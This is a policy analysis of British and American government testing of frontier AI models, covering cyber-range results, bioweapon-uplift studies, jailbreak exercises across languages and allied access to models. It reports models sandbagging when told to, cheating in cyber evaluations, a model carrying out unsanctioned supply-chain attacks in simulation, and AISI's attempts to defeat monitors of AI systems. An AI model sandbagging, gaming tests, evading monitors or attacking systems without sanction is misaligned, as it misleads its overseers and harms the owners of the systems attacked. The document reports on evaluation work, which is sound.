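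One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks based on recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

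The institutes also used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

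The range is also easier than a real network. It has a route built in for the attacker, no active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

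Every result appears under the joint name "UK AISI / CAISI", so it is unclear which institute did what. The cyber range probably came from AISI, which reported tests on two custom-built ranges in March 2026, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The charts are credited to CAISI. If AISI supplied the range, the US government learned from British work how far Kimi K3 could get through a whole network, though CAISI could have run the public benchmark by itself.

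The assessment also contains some information about American models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards switched off to get comparison scores. But these scores are mostly averages over unnamed models, so readers can see how far Kimi K3 trailed without learning much about any particular American model.

### Why a foreign model is easier to test together

Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 when the institutes tested it, and TechInformed reports that the company later published the weights, letting others run the model on their own computers. The institutes probably did not need a confidential agreement with Moonshot, and without one, no contract would have stopped them from exchanging or publishing their results. A developer's contract might stop them from doing so with an unreleased American model.

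Findings about Chinese models are also politically easier to publish. Assessing adversaries' AI is part of CAISI's mandate, and the administration and American companies welcome a finding that a Chinese model trails American ones. A joint finding about an American model could cost its developer sales or delay a release. The US government has also been moving its cyber tests of American models into a classified process, which makes joint publication harder. And AISI cannot test models when it loses access to them, as it did in 2026.

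Joint testing is new even for Chinese models. A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from AISI. The official recalls that CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. The Kimi K3 assessment was published just a week after the model's release. A British partner ready to publish may have made delay more awkward, or the administration may simply have been more eager to release this result.

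### American models since o1

The two institutes have published no joint test of an American model's capabilities since the o1 report of December 2024. UK AISI's list of publications, whose latest dated entries are from late October 2026, has several tests of American models that AISI published alone, but no further joint ones. The institutes may have run joint tests privately. They did stay in contact. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, names CAISI, under its latest name, as a partner in three years of testing and research.

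The institutes may have lost interest in this kind of report. OpenAI argued in 2025 that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than one-off tests before release, and months of work on safeguards do not naturally produce a table of scores. American officials may also have decided that the results were too sensitive to publish, or the developers may have objected.

A joint report needs both governments' agreement and, if the model is American and unreleased, probably the developer's too. This affects which findings the public sees. In 2024 the institutes reported on models roughly level with others already on sale. In 2025 the companies described flaws they had largely dealt with, and in 2026 the Kimi K3 assessment put American models well ahead. None of these findings was very embarrassing for anyone who had to approve their release. AISI has published more worrying results under its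 own name, including a September 2026 finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations. CAISI may have received those results early or produced similar ones itself, but the joint reports would not show this.

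## What British testing adds to America's own

The most detailed official findings about what American models can do come from tests that AISI ran and published alone. Some of these tests cover much the same subjects as American ones, while others cover subjects on which the US government has published little work of its own. Comparing the two countries' tests has been harder since June 2026, when the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

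### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI gave its first broad account of its results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI had tested more than 30 AI systems since November 2023, and the report concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI gave the models questions that software could mark, longer written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, and practical tasks in simulated environments. Each model normally attempted each task ten times. Specialists also attacked the models' safeguards, and volunteers tried tasks with and without a model's help.

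Scores rose steeply in every area that AISI tested for dangerous capabilities:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |

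The experts got only 38 per cent on the biology questions, so the best models scored about 61 per cent.

The experiments with volunteers are better evidence of risk than the question papers, because laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a smaller effect than being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the other group would have. AISI also tested some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory to make sure its marking scheme matched what would work. The models still could not design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from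 start to finish.

AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, this took experts 40 times as much effort with one model as with another released six months apart. AISI also found that models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, which is called sandbagging. It had seen no evidence of models sandbagging or trying to copy themselves to other computers unprompted. If models did start sandbagging unprompted, low scores in any government's tests would be much less reliable.

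An American official could learn from AISI's report how fast AI was improving, but not whether a particular model was dangerous, because AISI pooled its results and did not compare individual models or developers. AISI also withheld the details of its most sensitive tasks. The official would have needed the unpublished results to judge a particular model, and also to keep up with AI's progress, since some of the published estimates went out of date within weeks.

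### Claude Mythos Preview

One of those estimates was that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its internal estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That change raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

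Mythos Preview did too well for the test to measure it properly. It completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The US government could have seen the general trend without AISI, however, because the American evaluator METR had data on software tasks that implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

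AISI's cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a whole attack rather than one part of it, produced more distinctive evidence. In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the two institutes later used to test Kimi K3. The model begins with access to the network and must explore it, find weaknesses, and move from machine to machine until it controls all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. No model had finished it before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

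The April version failed on Cooling Tower, a second range built around the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure provided little evidence about whether it could attack the industrial part. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

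Ten attempts leave a lot of doubt about how often a model would succeed. If every attempt is independent and has the same probability of success, p, the probability of exactly k successes in ten is:

P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of ten. To get a 95 per cent interval for three successes, one finds the value of p at which three or more successes would happen just 2.5 per cent of the time, and the value at which three or fewer would. These are about 7 and 65 per cent. The same method gives the other intervals here, including those for AISI's later tests on a harder range, Zero Energy:

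| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

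The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap this large about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but how large an improvement is very uncertain.

Even one success shows that an attack is possible, as it did for Kimi K3. Ten attempts can also separate a model that succeeds fairly often from one that almost never does, since a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would fail all ten only about 3 per cent of the time. The exact rate may not matter much to someone defending a network, because an attacker can try again. An attacker with a 30 per cent success rate needs nine attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and one with a 7 per cent rate needs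 just over 40. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, though, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders.

For that reason AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. That was still useful to know in April, when Anthropic was giving the model to a limited group of organisations to look for security flaws. The American government could also find this out itself, because Anthropic had been giving CAISI access to models since 2024. It is not public whether CAISI tested the newer checkpoint. If it tested only the April version, it would have learned from AISI's second round of tests that the model had improved, which a single test before release can't show.

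### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI then built harder ranges, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike The Last Ones, it has no built-in route for the attacker.

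The simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate groups, each with its own accounts and permissions. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs security software on its machines, and has a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on a machine with network access but has no password for any of the company's Windows accounts. To succeed, it must recover a scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research group. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models this objective and no other help.

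AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The models did original security research to get into the company's systems, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and wrote or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models succeeded every time, so Zero Energy results now differ only in time and cost, and the range will be of limited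 use for measuring stronger models.

Several of the test's conditions helped the models:

- AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
- One Windows defence that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.
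- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router mistake is the most serious of these, because getting past the outer machines is a large part of what a hardened network is supposed to prevent. It doesn't fully explain the Astra models' success, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range and the Astra models still had to defeat the inner defences. But the result is stronger evidence of what the models could do once inside a company's network than of how they would get in. The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most companies now use cloud services. On the other hand, Zorz reports that AISI thought the models could do better with improved supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding them.

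Before releasing the Astra models, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that they had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's test fits the second description fairly well, and AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

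An American official could therefore have learned from OpenAI that the models might be exceptionally dangerous. AISI added evidence from a tester with no stake in OpenAI's sales or reputation, on a network that OpenAI had not designed. That evidence went beyond what at least one private tester had found. The AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings may not conflict, because "hardened" can mean many things and Zero Energy's router made the attack easier. Still, an official who had read only Irregular's assessment would probably have been less worried than one who had also read AISI's findings.

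AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, but published the results about two weeks after the release. If AISI told American officials in mid-November, OpenAI could still have delayed the launch. If officials first learned of the results from the published report, it was too late for a delay, but they could still have warned companies about their defences.

### What the administration stopped CAISI from publishing

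CAISI may have equally striking findings, but since June it has had little freedom to publish them. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order on classified cyber testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to the summary of the Journal's story in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

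The Journal relied on unnamed sources, who disagreed about whether the order made sense. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The timing was also odd, because CAISI had signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only a month earlier. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called that a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report.

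Later events support the Journal's account. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped making its reports public. On 8 November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research".

That description is slightly too strong. CAISI's name appeared on the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, six weeks after the reported instruction. In October the AI company Scale published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But DualChem is a test that agencies can use, not a finding about any particular model, and public reviews of American models do not seem to have resumed.

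The pause did not by itself reduce what the executive branch knew, since the testing continued. It mattered more to members of Congress, state governments, hospitals and power companies, who had lost their main official American source on what new models could do. UK AISI kept publishing, and by the end of October it had listed 18 new items since the June instruction, including research, software tools and joint statements with other countries. British reports became the best official evidence about some American models for Americans outside the executive branch. This is a form of reliance, even if the NSA and CAISI learned nothing from them.

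CAISI's independence was also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worried that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. The three senior staff due to move to the White House were to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters, and one of those two had reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports. If political pressure affected CAISI's findings, a British test of the same model would be valuable to American officials even if it exactly duplicated CAISI's work.

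### Money, staff and computing power

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Their budgets are strong evidence for this. According to the Associated Press, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

The gap in money for testing frontier models is probably smaller than eight to one, because AISI also does many other things. It studies how AI affects people's opinions and productivity, and it funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a grant programme to which AISI and its partners have committed £27 million. But CAISI also has other duties, including work on standards and assessments of foreign models, and its $10 million budget leaves it far less able to do all of them well.

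The budgets also put a rough limit on staff. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including salary, office and equipment, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and AISI's budget for 320, with nothing left for anything else. Both bodies must therefore have fewer. CAISI can borrow people from other agencies, but it probably could not match AISI's staff on its current budget. AISI already had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, six months after its launch.

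CAISI has also had trouble keeping directors. It hired and dismissed one within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was filling in. A testing body can run experiments without a permanent director, but it is harder to negotiate with developers or take an alarming result to a cabinet secretary.

Any difference in computing power between CAISI and AISI matters less for testing closed models, because developers run these models on their own machines and testers pay for or receive access to them. At the median prices, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 cost about $4,700, which CAISI could easily afford. A body needs much more computing power of its own to run large open-weight models or train models for research. AISI does some of this work, but the budgets do not show how much computing power either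 body has.

Building the range was probably the most demanding part of Zero Energy, and it took AISI five months. Some of the expertise came from SpecterOps, an American security company that CAISI or the NSA could also hire. But they would still need about five months to build a replacement. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete would roughly double in that period.

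Brundage's comparison of the two institutes is fair, but it is of little use for comparing the two governments. The NSA does not publish its budget or the number of people who test AI models, but it has decades of experience breaking into well-defended networks and could very likely build something harder than Zero Energy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the NSA shares responsibility for setting up the classified testing with the Treasury and CISA. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The NSA may therefore have to do much of the technical work. It is well able to do so, but the results would be more likely to remain secret.

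Outsiders know little about how far the US government's own testing has got. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. American agencies may have tested every model that AISI has tested, with better methods, or they may still be setting up their first tests.

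### Cyber security

British testing probably duplicates American work most in cyber security. CAISI's mandate covers it, the NSA has the skills, and the June order put the NSA in charge of a classified cyber test. Private American evaluators work on it too. If AISI stopped its cyber tests, the US government could probably still find out whether a new model was good at hacking.

Without British testing, the US government would lack a second opinion, and hacking tests go wrong often enough for that to matter. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, reaching the goal in ways the testers had not intended. A tester who misses this can mistake cheating for skill. Another AISI study that month found that raising the limit on how much computing a model may use changes its measured ability, so a tester who sets the limit low can badly underestimate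 the model. The NSA could make either mistake, and a British team with different tasks and limits might catch it.

Officials can also show British cyber results to people without a security clearance, a practical advantage over classified American ones. Hospitals and power companies, most of which cannot read an NSA assessment, can learn that two models broke into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars a time, and can read the NCSC's advice to reassess their defences. The NSA could write an unclassified summary of its own tests, but the administration has so far preferred to publish little.

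### Biology and chemistry

The British contribution looks larger in biology and chemistry. AISI has spent years comparing models with experts, measuring how much they help beginners, and checking AI-written protocols in a laboratory. These experiments take months and need specialists and volunteers, so CAISI could not replace them quickly on its present budget. DualChem is a similar American effort, but as a benchmark it mostly shows what a model knows, and it can't show whether a beginner would get further in a laboratory with the model's help than with a search engine.

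AISI has also begun to study questions that chatbot tests do not cover. In one October 2026 study, it examined specialised protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked well, but further training could undo its effect in some cases. In another, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from published papers. Some developers restrict who can download such tools, but the restriction achieves less if an agent can make a working copy from the paper.

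Still, the gap may be smaller than it looks. The classified tests under the June order probably do not fill it, because they cover only cyber capabilities, but other agencies have relevant expertise. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped CAISI with its biology tests in 2024, and they or other agencies may have done more since. Governments also have good reasons to keep such work secret, because a detailed account of where a model helped someone make a pathogen would be useful to an attacker. AISI itself publishes trends and leaves out the dangerous details. If AISI stopped sharing anything with the US government, the government could still read those trends, but it would lose the unpublished results on specific models, which are the ones that would matter in a decision about a release.

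### Loss of control

The US government probably gains most from AISI's work on whether models might act against their developers' wishes. CAISI's published mandate does not name this subject, and the classified cyber benchmark does not measure it. AISI has studied it since at least 2023, testing models for self-replication and later for sandbagging. In November 2025 it published the results of alignment tests on three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It has since tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

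In July 2026 AISI also described its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI systems. An outside government can't easily do this work without the companies' help, because the monitors aren't for sale and a company has to trust the testers with details of how it watches its own systems. CAISI could ask for the same access, but it would have to build the expertise and trust first.

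American organisations outside government do some of this testing. METR measures how long a task models can complete without human help. This helps officials judge how autonomous models are becoming, but not how willing they are to disobey. Developers test their own models for deception and other misbehaviour, and they know those models best, but a company deciding whether to release a product has an interest in the result. A government that relied on these two sources alone would have little independent evidence about whether a particular unreleased model was likely to deceive its users or evade monitoring.

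Secret American work could also close this gap, though that seems less likely than in cyber security. The NSA specialises in hacking, and Trump specifically ordered the agencies to measure it. No similar public order covers loss of control. A unit with $10 million a year, no permanent director and a mandate focused on weapons and cyber-attacks would have had to take up the subject largely on its own initiative.

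## What the international network and other allied testers contribute

AISI's findings would be easier to replace if other allies could produce similar ones. Several have government institutes that test AI models, and nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of such bodies. Members have learned a good deal from the Network's published work about how to test models, but very little about American models before their release.

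### How the Network began and changed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to create a network of public institutes like Britain's, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

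The United States led the Network at first, and Britain was due to take over after November 2025, as Yoo reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025). By then both countries had dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. Members discussed doing the same for the Network at a July 2025 meeting in Canada, but some objected and the name stayed. The objectors gave way at a meeting in San Diego in December, after Britain led calls for a change, as Yoo described in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025).

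The official reason for the new name, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the science of measurement had to keep pace with AI. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, gave a similar explanation. Politics probably played a part too, since the Trump administration disliked the word "safety" and the new name made it easier for the Americans to stay in the network.

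The United States stayed in the Network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, although Britain became the Network's coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and says it still takes part to promote technical practices that favour innovation and American values, and to "advocate for U.S. interests". The stated aims do not include learning about American models from the other members.

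### Three joint exercises

The Network published the results of three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The American role shrank each time.

| Results | Models | Tasks | Institutes that ran the main tests | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | Joint leader |
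| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Singapore, UK | Helped analyse the hacking results |
| July 2025 | Six models, identified only by letters | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia | Not a named participant |

The first exercise was a trial run, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The three institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, mainly to find out whether they would get the same results. They knew that two of the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

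The American and Singaporean teams at first got different scores for the model on the mathematics problems, 96.4 per cent and 89.9 per cent respectively. They compared code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had used different methods to pick out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, so the test's settings had caused more than half of the mistakes the Singaporean team first counted.

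The reading test produced a larger gap, and this time nobody had made an error. The teams used a measure called F1, which combines precision, P (how much of the model's answer belongs in the correct one), with recall, R (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The British team got 73.3 per cent, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the other two used basic prompts. An American official who saw only the British score would have underestimated what the model could do by about nine points.

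For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test safeguards on two more downloadable models: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

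Another AI model graded the answers first, and people fluent in each language then checked the grades. They found errors, particularly in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which models have less training data. This checking is probably the most useful thing the smaller members offer the United States, because CAISI would need to find speakers of all these languages to do the same work itself. But outsiders learned little about Google from the exercise, because Vij and colleagues anonymised the scores, so readers cannot tell which belong to Gemma 2 and which to Mistral Large.

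The UK led a separate strand on hacking, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises. Testers ran Mistral Large on 40 tasks from the public Cybench collection, ten times each in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French test, also ten times each. American staff helped to analyse the results.

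The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two models in the fraud and data-leak tests passed 46 per cent of the time on average, and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, where the models only had to answer questions, pass rates reached about 99 per cent in some categories.

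Those low figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Comparisons between languages are also rough, because each model attempted 156 tasks per language, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, and mistakes in translating the tools caused some failures. The larger model's pass rates ranged from 33 to 57 per cent across languages, which is too wide a range to be due to chance alone, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

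AISI also led the hacking strand of this exercise, running the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They varied one setting at a time on two open models to see which settings affected the scores. Doubling one model's limit of 2.5 million tokens made almost no difference, although the model had used up that limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. Both models' scores had largely levelled off before they reached a million tokens.

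AISI's 2026 work on such limits suggests the opposite, so that result would be a bad guide to testing today's frontier models. Methods developed on public models need to be checked again on the models that governments worry about most, and most Network members may have no chance to do this.

The Network named no unreleased American models. Llama and Gemma came from American companies, but both were already public. The third exercise is less clear, because Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters and two of them had closed weights. Those two were probably also public, since staff from many governments read the transcripts and a developer would have little reason to show them an unreleased model in an exercise mainly about how to test agents.

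### The 2026 agreement on good practice

The Network has since concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026 it published points on which its members agreed, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises them. Members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before designing it, estimate the uncertainty in their results, read transcripts for signs that something went wrong, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They could not agree on what information testers should share, and listed it as an open question.

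They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its contents:

- how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of the test
- how to make two institutes' results comparable, including the model's settings and the scoring rules
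- how to draw out a model's full ability
- how to keep logs and find faults in the test

The guide builds on American work, notably NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks. The United States can therefore influence how other governments test models, which fits NIST's stated aims for taking part.

In an essay on the question left open in February, Canada's institute favoured as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold details such as dangerous biological questions and working jailbreaks. The French institute advised testers with limited resources to ask first what decision a test would inform, who would make it, and what result would change the next step. By that standard, the three joint exercises would have been of little use to an American official deciding how to respond to a new model, because the institutes had not designed them to inform such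 decisions.

The United States had just restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos, and the delegates in Seoul wanted the US government to give them relevant information earlier before it took any similar step, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). The allies had little information of their own to offer Washington about the models that mattered most that summer.

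### Sharing methods and sharing findings

Inspect, AISI's free testing software, lets governments share testing methods without sharing their findings. A tester gives it a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect runs the attempts and saves a log of the model's messages, commands and scores. The findings are in this log, which a government can withhold when it shares the software and tasks.

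CAISI and the other American users of Inspect can download it without asking AISI, but they get none of AISI's logs. If AISI improves Inspect after testing an unreleased model, American users can have the improvement the next day without knowing that the model exists.

The United States also supplies testing methods to its allies. For the third exercise, the testers used the version of the Cybench tasks that CAISI had published online. This American code helped Britain, Australia and the EU test two open models in an exercise that did not list CAISI as a participant and did not depend on CAISI seeing the results.

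Shared methods make findings more useful when a government is free to pass them on. In the first exercise, the teams used two software packages, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and had to work out afterwards why their scores differed. In the second, the hacking testers agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, which made the results quicker to review. If AISI sent CAISI a log of an American model's attempts to break into a network, CAISI's staff could probably read it the same day, check the settings and look for cheating. They would not have to trust a single percentage, as a reader of the British F1 score would.

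The log of an unreleased model may contain a working attack, and AISI still needs the developer's permission to send the log, even if the testers use the same software. The three institutes could exchange everything on Llama because Meta had already published the model.

### What other allies can see

Some allies now have access to American models that the public cannot use, but mostly through their cyber-defence agencies, which want to use the models to find flaws in their own countries' software. A bank that scans its systems with Mythos learns about those systems, but may discover the model's other capabilities only by accident.

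The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has gone further and is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 itself. It began in September 2026, after months of negotiation. Abdullahi notes in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (2026) that European officials could now examine the model independently instead of relying on Anthropic's assessment. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), Anthropic had promised access three months earlier and was still withholding the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

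Anthropic had never put Mythos 5 on general sale, so ENISA was testing a model that most people could not use. But selected partners had already been using it for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA's results could therefore give American officials a second opinion but little early warning. The agency had done better with OpenAI, which had already given it access to its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

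Japan got access to Mythos sooner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister on 12 May 2026 that the Japanese government and companies would have access within two weeks, according to *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that the government and some financial institutions had it by early June, for cyber defence. Since Bessent announced the access, the US government presumably already knew a good deal about the model.

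Japan's AI institute also signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, announced in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). The memorandum covers the exchange of information and good practice on how companies assess their models' abilities, limits and risks, but it includes no promise of early access.

On 3 June 2026, South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws (Reuters, *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*). Nine days later, American export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively shut out the Korean agencies and companies that had just joined the programme, according to Hong (2026), *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*.

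Korea's AI Safety Institute has its own agreements with developers. Its June 2026 memorandum with OpenAI covers evaluation methods, benchmarks and technical information for testing in Korean, according to MLex (2026). A memorandum between the science ministry and Anthropic the same month looks more promising, because the institute and Anthropic agreed to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and agents (Digital Today, 2026). If Anthropic includes unreleased models, the institute could one day have findings that CAISI lacks.

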